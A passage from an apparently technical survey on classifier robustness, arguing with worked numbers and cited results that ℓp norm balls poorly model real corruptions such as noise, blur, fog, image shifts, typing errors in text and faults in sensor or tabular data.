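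There is reason to doubt that it would. Suppose changing 25 pixels in a black-and-white image turns a 3 into a 5, and the most similar 5 among the training examples differs from the 3 in 100 pixels, including those 25. The threat along that direction is 2 × 25/100 = 0.5, so the measure allows the change. People now read the altered digit as a 5, but it is still closer to the original 3 than to the training example. Adding more examples would help only if one of them differed from the original in fewer than 50 pixels.

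## Image corruptions that lie far from the clean image

The altered digits show that a small change can give an image a new label. Accidental corruptions often move an image far from the clean version without changing what it shows. The distance depends on the picture as well as on the strength of the corruption.

The table gives the ℓ2 distance that each of seven changes produces in three 32×32 colour images. The first image is uniform grey, with every value at 0.5. The second is black on the left half and white on the right. The third has vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Each image is assumed to continue in the same way beyond its edges, and values stay between 0 and 1. The largest possible distance between two images of this size is √3072 ≈ 55.4, which requires every value to change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

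| Change | Uniform grey | Half black, half white | One-pixel stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 0.1 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Blur: average each pixel with its left and right neighbours | 0 | 4.6 | 37.0 |
| Halve the contrast | 0 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Fog: mix equally with a pale grey of 0.8 | 8.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Cover an 8×8 patch with black (in the white half of the second image) | 6.9 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
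| Shift the picture sideways by one pixel | 0 | 9.8 | 55.4 |

### Noise

Gaussian noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich associate with low light, adds an independent random change of standard deviation σ to each of an image's 3,072 values. As in randomised smoothing, its typical ℓ2 size is σ√3072, or about 5.5 for σ = 0.1. Brightening every value by 0.1 gives the same ℓ2 size, but makes the picture paler rather than grainy. The ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any value, is 0.1 for the brightening and typically about 0.37 for the noise.

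Gaussian noise is unbounded, so before clipping no ball contains every noisy version of an image. A ball contains a noisy image only with some probability. For ℓ2 balls, this probability changes abruptly with the radius because thousands of independent changes average out. Noise with σ = 0.1 falls outside a ball of radius 5.4 about 98% of the time, but outside a ball of radius 5.7 only about 1% of the time. For an ℓ∞ ball, containment depends on the largest absolute change to any value. At radius 8/255, about three quarters of the values in a typical noisy image exceed the limit. The radius must reach about 0.47 before the probability that any value exceeds it falls to 1%.

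Clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 bounds the noise, but the bound of 55.4 covers every possible image. Clipping also makes the size of the noise depend on the image. It stops black values from getting darker and white values from getting lighter, so it cancels about half of the changes in an image that contains only black and white values.

Even without clipping, shot noise moves bright pictures farther from their clean versions than it moves dark ones. Light reaches the sensor as separate photons, and the random variation in a photon count grows with the square root of the average count. If full intensity corresponds to 100 photons on average, the standard deviation is 0.1 for a pixel value of 1 and 0.05 for a value of 0.25.

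Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, sets scattered values to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. If it changes 1% of the values in the grey image, about 31 values change by 0.5 each. The ℓ2 distance is then only 2.8, but the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5, and would be the same if only one value had changed. The ℓ0 distance describes this corruption best.

### Blur, contrast and fog

Blur replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The ImageNet-C code adapted in the software library yamle produces defocus blur by averaging over a disc. The weights add up to 1, so uniform regions don't change. In the half-black image, the three-pixel blur changes only the two columns beside the edge, each by a third. In the striped image, it changes every value by two thirds, which turns the white stripes dark grey and the black stripes light grey.

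Blurring replaces each pixel value with an average of nearby values, so the value cannot change by more than the local range. Photographs are mostly smooth, so their ℓ2 distances under blur tend to be moderate. A single sharp edge can still make the ℓ∞ distance large.

Lowering the contrast moves every value towards the mean of the picture. If m is that mean and c is the share of the contrast that remains, the new value is m + c(x − m), and the ℓ2 distance is

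(1 − c) × s × √3072,

where s is the standard deviation of the values in the picture. Halving the contrast gives 13.9 when s = 0.5, 2.8 when s = 0.1, and 0 for a uniform picture. Nearly every value changes, so the operation strains ℓ0 and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance depends on the value farthest from the mean.

Fog also pulls the values together, but towards a pale grey. If half of the mixture is fog with a brightness of 0.8, a black value rises to 0.4, a value of 0.8 stays the same, and a white value falls to 0.9. An entirely black image moves 22.2, far more than a pale one. The fog pattern in ImageNet-C is random, so two foggy versions of the same street image at the same severity can lie at different distances from the clear image.

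### Compression and occlusion

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely striped, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The rounding error per pattern is at most half a step. In a simplified version with the same step q for every pattern and with separate colour channels, converting between pixel values and pattern strengths preserves ℓ2 distances, so the whole image moves by at most (q/2) × √3072, which is 2.8 for q = 0.1.

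The actual error depends on the picture, but this bound holds for every picture and fits the neighbourhood model better than anything else in this section. The ℓ∞ distance is less predictable because the rounding errors in one block can add up at one pixel, and the same calculation only shows that no value moves by more than 0.4.

An object in front of the lens, such as a leaf, replaces some values and leaves the rest unchanged. A black 8×8 patch on a white background changes 64 × 3 = 192 values by 1, which gives an ℓ2 distance of √192 ≈ 13.9 and the maximum ℓ∞ distance of 1. Only 6% of the values change, so ℓ0 is again the most suitable of the four distances. If the area behind the patch was already dark, with values of 0.1, the ℓ2 distance falls to 1.4. These distances depend only on how much the pixel values change, not on whether the patch covers the sky or an animal's head.

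### Shifts and rotations

Shifting an image moves its pixel values without changing them, but a norm compares the two images position by position. A larger shift can therefore give a smaller distance. Moving the one-pixel stripes by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, so the distance is 55.4, the largest possible. Moving them by two pixels restores the original image, and the distance is 0.

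Rotation moves pixels more the farther they are from the centre. Rotating a 32×32 image by 30° moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 8 pixels. Most rotated pixels land between grid positions, so the program has to blend neighbouring values, which blurs the image slightly.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, compared two 32×32 photographs, of a dog and a horse, with copies that had been shifted and rotated slightly. Each copy still looks much like the original, yet at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values differed, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87.

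The photographs came from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how well classifiers handle such changes. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for the 299×299 ImageNet photographs. For each image they tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted the image as a failure if any combination produced a wrong label. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks in per cent.

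| Data set | Clean images | Random shift and rotation | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

The random column is more relevant to accidental corruptions, and even there CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by almost 32 points. However, a 30° tilt is clearly visible, and the test does not measure how often cameras tilt that far. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, to rule out lost content at the edges as the cause. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 6.6%.

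Gradient-based search works well inside norm balls, but here it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 62.7%, while grid search showed that worst-case accuracy was 2.8% or lower. The loss has many shallow peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient-based search stops at one of them. Training within an ℓ∞ ball did not help, as accuracy under the worst combination of angle and shift was 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on MNIST. Training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a vote over several transformed copies of each image raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

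One-pixel shifts still changed the outputs of much larger networks in 2024. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a 224×224 window by one pixel within slightly larger ImageNet photographs. For 6.6% of the images, at least one such shift changed the label predicted by DINOv2, a network trained on a very large image collection. They also used the network's internal description of each picture to find the most similar one among 1,300 pictures of the same class. A one-pixel shift changed the match for 38% of the images.

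Shifman and Weiss moved a window because this roughly mimics a small turn of the camera. One column of the scene leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. Many earlier methods guarantee a constant output only under cyclic shifts, where the column that leaves on one side reappears on the other. A neighbourhood of cyclic shifts does not generally contain the picture from the turned camera, because the new column shows part of the scene that is not in x. One network with a cyclic guarantee still returned a different nearest picture for 10% of the images after a realistic one-pixel shift.

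Their own remedy is to score every smaller window in the picture by a fixed rule and classify only the window with the highest score. After a small shift, the same window usually scores highest, so the network receives identical values. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of changed search results from 38% to about 5% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

### Distances measured on CIFAR-10-C

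*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) measured the average ℓ2 distance between clean and corrupted images for all 15 main corruption types in CIFAR-10-C.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 3.26 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 5.34 |
| Shot noise | 1.67 | 2.35 | 3.68 | 4.22 | 5.13 |
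| Impulse noise | 3.08 | 4.37 | 5.35 | 6.92 | 8.20 |
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.98 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 4.70 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 3.51 | 4.33 | 4.32 | 4.97 |
| Zoom blur | 3.04 | 3.56 | 4.20 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 5.83 | 6.60 | 9.10 | 12.17 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.14 | 11.39 | 10.45 | 10.26 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 5.54 | 7.18 | 8.45 | 10.20 |
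| Brightness | 2.26 | 4.59 | 6.85 | 9.01 | 12.95 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.83 | 9.51 |
| Elastic stretching | 7.37 | 6.79 | 6.11 | 5.67 | 4.76 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.48 | 3.04 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 1.95 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

Kireev and colleagues described these distances as an order of magnitude larger than 0.1, the ℓ2 radius that worked best in their adversarial training. This is a cautious summary, since all but one of the 75 averages are more than ten times that radius, and the largest is about 130 times. The mean of all 75 is about 5.1, roughly ten times the usual leaderboard radius of 0.5. Only defocus blur at its lowest severity has an average below 0.5.

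Distance from the clean image can fall as severity increases. It falls at every step for elastic stretching, peaks at severity 3 for frost, and goes up and down for frosted-glass blur. Distance also does not reliably indicate how much harm a corruption does. Fog and brightness lie at similar distances, but Kireev and colleagues found that fog reduced accuracy much more.

These averages alone do not give the exceedance probability, because the distance may vary widely between images. For Gaussian noise it varies little, apart from the effect of clipping, so nearly every image leaves a ball of radius 0.5 at the higher severities. The distance for blur varies much more, and smooth images may stay inside the ball.

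### Equal distances, different pictures

Engineers often report ℓ2 distance as mean squared error, which is the squared distance divided by the number of values. Wang, in *"Lena" Image with Different Types of Distortions*, distorted a standard grey test photograph in seven ways, adjusting the strengths so that every mean squared error fell between 215 and 225 on the 0-to-255 scale. An error of 225 corresponds to a typical change of 15 brightness steps per value, or an ℓ2 distance of about 3.3 on a 3,072-value image with values rescaled to 0–1. On Wang's quality index, which is calculated by a formula rather than from viewers' ratings and equals 1 for identical images, the uniformly brightened or darkened version scored 0.99, the one with altered contrast 0.94, the blurred one 0.35 and the compressed one 0.29.

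Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 participants in total, in which each person labelled 25 pictures from ten possible classes. One group saw clean pictures, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw pictures altered by the same amount but designed to mislead people as well as the network. For the ℓ0 study, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand. In the other two, a program altered CIFAR-10 photographs, preserving the original structure as much as possible for the second group and disturbing it for the third.

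| Limit on the change | Clean | Altered to mislead the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: about 4.5% of the pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. In the ℓ0 study, people were confident in their wrong answers, so the digits had turned into other digits. In the other two studies, their confidence dropped sharply, which suggests that many of the photographs had become hard to recognise rather than clearly showing something else. The limits are also generous, since the ℓ2 limit of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard radius and the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the corresponding radius. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might preserve similarity.

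### What a larger ball lets in

Enlarging the ball to contain the shifted stripes would require a radius of 55.4, and a ball of that size contains every possible image.

Less extreme corruptions cause the same difficulty. If a photograph's values have a standard deviation of 0.2, a plain grey image with the same mean lies 0.2 × √3072 ≈ 11.1 away, which is less than the average distance for the heaviest snow in CIFAR-10-C. A ball that contains the snowy version of such a photograph can therefore also contain a blank picture. An unrelated photograph with the same mean and spread typically lies √2 × 11.1 ≈ 15.7 away, so balls of equal radius around the two photographs overlap once the radius exceeds about 7.8. If the photographs show different objects, no classifier can be robust on both beyond that radius.

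A ball large enough to contain corrupted copies of an image can also contain unaltered images from other classes. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s. A 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 moves a black and white digit by about 4.0 after clipping, so a ball around the 7 that contains its noisy copies also contains the 9.

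Three numbers, two for the shift and one for the angle, describe every transformation that Engstrom and colleagues allowed. The transformed versions of x form a thin, curved set in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A ball around x that reaches the farthest of them extends equally far in all other directions, most of which have nothing to do with shifts or rotations. The ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power 3,072, so increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

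In the error-rate inequality, a larger ball raises the robust error R. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the uniform grey image, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. A classifier can give that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes at least 90% of the inputs are vulnerable and R is at least 0.9. Even Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 requires a radius of 0.47 to reduce the exceedance probability α to 1%. At the usual radius of 8/255, R can be much lower, but α is almost 1, so the bound is just as uninformative.

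## Corruptions with no usable distance or no clean counterpart

A foggy photograph may be far from its clear original, but the distance between them can still be computed because both contain the same number of values. In text, a single typing error can change the number of values the model receives, so the two inputs can no longer be compared value by value.

### One wrong key

Most language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and represent each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Suppose an invented vocabulary contains every letter and the pieces "the", "ice", "melted", "mel" and "ed", and the tokeniser always takes the longest piece that fits. It splits "the ice melted" into three tokens. If a typist hits y instead of t in the last word, the tokeniser splits "melyed" into "mel", "y" and "ed", and the sentence has five tokens. With 1,000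 numbers per embedding, the clean input has 3,000 numbers and the corrupted one has 5,000, so no ℓp distance between them is defined.

A ball around the clean embeddings doesn't help, because almost all of its points are not text. Suppose the embedding of "melted" is (0, 0) and the nearest other token lies at (1, 0). The only token in a ball of radius 0.9 is "melted" itself, so a certificate for that ball covers no typing errors. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover even the smallest edits.

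Enlarging the region until it covers the edits also brings in unrelated texts. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) considers a box that contains the embeddings of every text made by replacing one character. The replacement may be at any position, so the box has to allow every character at every position. A box built for one change to "cat" therefore also contains "dog" and every other text of the same length.

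The usual alternative is edit distance, the smallest number of single-element changes that turn one sequence into another. If the allowed changes are insertions, deletions and substitutions, it is called Levenshtein distance. Write a⁻ for the sequence a without its first element. Then

- lev(a, b) is the length of b if a is empty, and the length of a if b is empty
- lev(a, b) = lev(a⁻, b⁻) if a and b start with the same element
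- lev(a, b) = 1 + min( lev(a⁻, b), lev(a, b⁻), lev(a⁻, b⁻) ) otherwise.

The three terms in the minimum correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. The distance from "melted" to "melyed" is 1, for one substitution. The distance from "melted" to "meltde" is 2, because swapping the last two letters takes two of the allowed changes.

The elements can be characters or tokens, and the distance depends on which are used. In the invented vocabulary, "melyed" is one character edit away from "melted" but three token edits away, because the typo replaces one token and adds two. A certificate for one or two token edits would not cover this typo.

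A small edit distance also does not guarantee that the label stays the same. Changing one letter turns "the room is now clean" into "the room is not clean", which reverses the guest's opinion. Huang and colleagues therefore call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

### Certificates for a number of edits

Unlike a norm ball, an edit ball is finite. A text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 30 has at most 5,930 neighbours at distance 1, and a computer can test them all. At distance 2 there are more than ten million.

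Randomised smoothing avoids the enumeration. Before the vote, the smoothed classifier deletes each token in each copy independently with probability p, instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose label A receives a share μ of the votes at the clean text x, and x' differs from x by r substituted tokens.

1. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all r tokens in which the texts differ. The surviving tokens then have the same distribution for x and x'.
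2. At x, at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes can come from the other copies. A therefore wins at least μ − (1 − p^r) from copies that x and x' have in common.
3. A also wins those votes at x', so its share there is at least μ − 1 + p^r.

With two labels, A remains the top label as long as this value exceeds one half. *RS-Del* (2023) gives the resulting radius in closed form, and *CERT-ED* (2024) shows that r substitutions are the worst case among all mixtures of r edits. Containment is the assumption that x' is at most r edits from x.

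With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the bound is 0.52 at r = 6 and 0.47 at r = 7, so the certificate covers six token edits. Two slips like "melyed" would use all six. Even a unanimous vote would not raise the radius at this deletion rate, and at p = 0.5 the 99% vote would certify no edits. Large radii therefore require the base classifier to classify correctly after most of the text has been deleted, which is easier when the text is long.

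Huang and colleagues used this fact by letting the deletion rate rise with length. If the rate is 0.9 for an average text of 200 tokens, their basic rule deletes 98% of a text of 1,000 tokens, so both keep about 20. Inserting or deleting a token then changes the rate, so the proof has to compare votes taken at two different rates. On four text-classification data sets, the mean certified radius was on average over 50% larger than with earlier methods. The median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one further edit to a 200-token text multiplies that number by roughly ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude may amount to only four or five edits.

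Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained certificates without sampling. They multiplied bounds for each layer of a small convolutional network to limit how much its scores can change per character edit, then divided the margin by that limit, as in the earlier derivation for ℓ2 balls. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, their most accurate network classified 74.8% of clean texts correctly. The method certified 38.8% of texts at distance 1 and 13.9% at distance 2. Testing every neighbour showed that the true figure at distance 1 was 62.1%, so the method failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. But it took about a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive test took 29 seconds and was too slow to run at distance 2.

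The method does not cover tokenisers or the transformer, which is the architecture of today's large language models. As the tokenisation example suggests, a per-character bound would have to allow for the largest change one character can make to the whole token sequence.

### What typing errors do to current models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words of each question, or swapped two neighbouring characters. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over four benchmarks of reading, common sense and arithmetic.

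| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Extended reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to the errors. Zhu and colleagues tried spell-checkers and prompts to reason step by step, but neither reliably restored accuracy in the models they tested.

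Fillers such as "um" had almost no effect. Adding "Um," to the start of a question and lower-casing the original first letter takes five character edits, while a neighbouring-key error takes one. Edit distance therefore ranks the filler as the larger corruption, even though the key error does more harm.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to broken-up tokens, which draw the model's attention away from relevant parts of the question. Across 4,160 examples, the degree of break-up was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong. Their controlled comparison is less convincing. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with key errors and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, but 68.2% with swaps, which break up tokens as much as key errors do. Swaps lowered the same model's score by 28 points in the main experiment but by only about one point here.

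Swapping digits in an arithmetic problem can also change the correct answer, for example by turning 48 into 84, so the original label no longer applies. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, excluded numbers from their typing errors for this reason. They tested 18 open models in 12 languages and still found consistent losses, which were larger on mathematical reasoning than on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

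They also compared two ways of generating errors. One followed each language's keyboard layout and the division of keys between the hands, and the other applied the same four operations at random. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences natural with the first method and 4.8 with the second. The models performed better on the realistic errors, possibly because their training text contained similar ones. An edit ball includes both kinds of error without distinguishing between them.

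Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, checked label preservation directly. A language model judged whether altered questions still contained everything needed for the original answer, and three human experts also judged the riskiest changes. The questions passed in 99.8% of the judged cases, so the label-change probability β for these alterations is roughly 0.2%. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst kind of word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the commercial models had no clear advantage.

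The loss depends on the model and the task in ways that are hard to predict. In *LANTERN* (2026), noisy text reduced Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 10.6% in one test, while some other small models lost almost nothing or improved slightly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found typing errors more harmful than swapped words, which lowered the accuracy of 28 models by an average of 2.2 points. Converting the text to lower case did not change any model's accuracy at all, which suggests that the requests may already have been in lower case. This result is therefore weak evidence about robustness to lost capitals.

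### Text inside damaged images

When a model extracts text from a picture, a small smear can turn an 8 into a 3, so a continuous change in the pixels becomes a discrete change in the text. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models on questions about receipts, documents, charts and tables after simulated damage to the images. A pilot with six models set 18 types of damage to the same four levels of LPIPS, a distance designed to match human perception. Pixelation then lowered accuracy by an average of 46% of its clean value and frost by 2%, so LPIPS was a poor guide to the harm. The main test left out pixelation because it made characters unrecognisable.

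In that test, 18 systems kept an average of 82.6% of their clean accuracy on documents and similar images under the worst of 15 conditions, and 67.6% on charts, diagrams and tables. Both figures are for a single condition applied to all images. Choosing the worst condition for each image separately, as in robust error, could only lower them.

Whether a misspelling preserves the label also depends on the task. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 English, Chinese and Korean documents and rendered the altered text as page images, to test whether models copy the errors or silently correct them. A correct transcription must preserve misspellings such as "melyed". A model whose output stayed constant across the edit ball would therefore fail this test, though it would be ideal for answering questions about the same page.

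### Tables, sensors and sound

Faults in numerical records can leave the length unchanged and still make a ball useless. If a clerk enters a parcel's weight in grams in a field meant for kilograms, 1.2 becomes 1,200. The distance is 1,198.8, and a ball of that radius around 1.2 contains every weight the firm is likely to handle. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, multiplying by 1,000 moves every weight by the same distance, 3, but the ball still runs from 0.0012 to 1,200, and the fault can produce only 1,200.

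A stuck sensor repeats its last reading. If a thermometer freezes at 20 °C in the afternoon and the air cools to 8 °C by midnight, the error grows to 12 degrees, but if the temperature stays constant, the same fault causes no error. The distance between the corrupted and clean readings therefore depends on the weather rather than on the severity of the fault, and every wrong reading is a value that a working thermometer could have produced.

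Internet telephony sends sound in short packets, and at 16,000 samples per second a 20-millisecond packet holds 320 samples. If the receiver fills a lost packet with zeros, the ℓ2 distance is 0 during silence and about 1.8 during speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1. If the receiver instead joins the packets on either side, every later sample moves 320 positions earlier, and comparing the signals position by position is as misleading as it is for shifted stripes. An edit distance that counts packets is 0 when zeros replace a silent packet and 1 in the other cases.

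Robust learning theory has studied missing fields for longer. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) traces worst-case training against missing or damaged features at test time to Globerson and Roweis in 2006. Later work distinguished fields that go missing independently of the record from fields whose absence depends on it, as when people with high incomes leave the income question blank. A worst-case model covers both if its neighbourhood includes the resulting blanks.

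### A list instead of a distance

Many of these faults have only a limited number of possible results. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) built a theory on this fact, and *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) extended it. Each clean input x has a set ρ(x) of at most k possible corrupted inputs, and the risk of a classifier is its robust error with ρ(x) in place of N(x). This definition needs no distance, and the corrupted inputs need not belong to the same space as the clean ones, so ρ(x) can include a record with a blank field. Label preservation is still an assumption.

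The table counts the possible versions of one input, including the clean one, for some of the faults above.

| Fault | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| One of ten fields multiplied by 1,000 | 11 |
| A sensor stuck from some point in 24 hourly readings | 24 |
| Up to two of ten fields missing | 56 |
| One character edit in a text of 100 characters, alphabet of 30 | at most 5,931 |
| Up to three of 50 audio packets lost and replaced by silence | 20,876 |

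Certifying an input means running the classifier on every version. Even the list for lost packets takes fewer than the 100,000 runs that Cohen and colleagues used on noisy copies of one photograph. The error-rate inequality applies unchanged, with α as the probability that the list omits the actual corruption. Two unit errors in one record, for example, would count towards α.

To train a classifier, Attias and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary who picks the corruption:

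1. For each training example, give all its possible versions equal weight.
2. Find the classifier with the lowest weighted error.
3. Increase the weight of every version that this classifier gets wrong, then rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1 for each example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. In use, pick one of the T classifiers at random for each input.

With n training examples, T ≥ 4n log(k)/ε² rounds bring the training error within ε of the lowest error that any random mixture of the available classifiers can achieve. For n = 1,000 examples, k = 56 versions and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million rounds, each requiring a full training run. The procedure is more useful as evidence that the problem is solvable in principle than as a practical method.

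The error on new data stays within ε of the training error if the sample size is of the order of

(1/ε²) × ( k log(k) × V + log(1/δ) ),

where V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples, where the bound of Feige and colleagues required sixteen times as many. The dependence on k is the drawback. By this formula, moving from 56 versions to 20,876 multiplies the main term by about 920. The formula is an upper limit, so fewer examples may be enough.

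Besides a list, the learner needs a clean input from which to generate it. For some corruptions, no such input exists.

### Scenes with no clean version

A photograph of a snowbound road, like the wildlife camera's night picture, has no clean counterpart. A summer photograph from the same spot would not supply one, because it would show a different scene. In winter, snow hides the lane markings, drivers follow the ruts instead, and ploughs replace bicycles. The correct answer to "where can a car drive?" may differ too. Without a clean counterpart, nobody can measure the exceedance probability.

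Researchers can still compare accuracy on two separate collections, but the difference reflects both the weather and the change of scene. Suppose a classifier recognises 96% of cars and 56% of ploughs in any weather. If ploughs make up 2.5% of the clear-day photographs and 30% of the snowy ones, accuracy falls from 95% to 84%, although snow does not affect its accuracy on either class.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some simulated, like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and others natural, like newly collected photographs. To separate robustness from overall accuracy, they measured whether each model did better on the new photographs than its accuracy on the standard test set predicted. Models robust to simulated corruptions often showed little or no added robustness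 to natural changes. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but even then much of the gap between accuracy on the standard test set and on the new photographs remained.

The same difficulty arises in more recent work on documents. A faded historical page has no clean scan, so its transcription has to come from a person who reads the damaged original. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Uruguayan archives, warns that benchmarks consist largely of clean, modern documents. High scores on them may partly reflect a model's skill at predicting likely words. On badly damaged pages, that skill can lead the model to produce fluent text that the page does not contain. Cheng and colleagues state that their simulated damage is not meant to reproduce real damage.

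### When one cause affects every input

If a camera takes ten pictures during one foggy minute, they all contain the same fog and show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent samples. The error-rate inequality bounds the probability of an error on each picture, but it does not limit how often errors occur on several pictures together.

Suppose the bound is 1% per frame, and a vehicle fails to brake only if all ten frames are misclassified. If errors were independent, the probability of failure would be at most 0.01^10, or one in a hundred million trillion. Without independence, the bound for all ten is 1%, and the true probability can be that high if errors occur only in fog thick enough to ruin every frame in the minute. If the vehicle relies on a majority vote instead, the bound is weaker. The expected number of wrong frames is at most 0.1, so by Markov's inequality the probability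 that five or more are wrong is at most 0.1/5, or 2%.

Certificates do not have this weakness as long as containment and label preservation hold. If all ten clean frames are answered correctly and certified, and each corrupted frame lies in its clean frame's neighbourhood, then the answers on all ten corrupted frames are right, however closely the corruptions are related. The dependence enters through α and the vulnerable inputs, since thick fog can push every frame out of its ball at once and a difficult scene can make every frame vulnerable.

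A single cause can corrupt many inputs at once, even when equipment is redundant. Two cameras on one vehicle face the same fog, and a software update that mixes up grams and kilograms corrupts every record in the warehouse. A keyboard with a dead "e" key drops the letter from every word that contains it. A test that alters a random 10% of words will almost never produce that pattern. To estimate how often such failures coincide, an engineer has to sample whole mornings, updates or keyboards rather than single frames, records or words.

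## Whether robustness inside a ball extends beyond it

Training for stability inside a small ball would still be worthwhile if it also made a classifier more accurate on fog, blur and other corruptions far outside it. Researchers have tested for this effect since 2018 and found that it depends on the corruption, the data set and the training radius.

### Stability as a minimum requirement

The best argument for the ball is that every digital photograph contains rounding errors and a little sensor noise, so a classifier that fails under changes too small to see is unreliable even without fog or blur. Siedel and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under barely perceptible random noise as a minimum requirement. They chose six kinds of such noise for each data set by looking at sample images. On average, this noise raised the error rate of an ordinary network from 5.4% to about 6.3% on CIFAR-10,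 from 23.2% to 26.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.4% to 37.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Training on random noise from almost any norm removed the extra errors on CIFAR-100, but usually raised the error rate on clean images by one to six percentage points.

A small change can also cause errors when it is added to a large one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, it scored 57% when the noise was added in memory, but 10% on the published files, which hold the same kind of noisy images after JPEG compression that people can hardly see. A certificate around the clean photograph would not have helped, because the noisy one lies far outside any certified ball.

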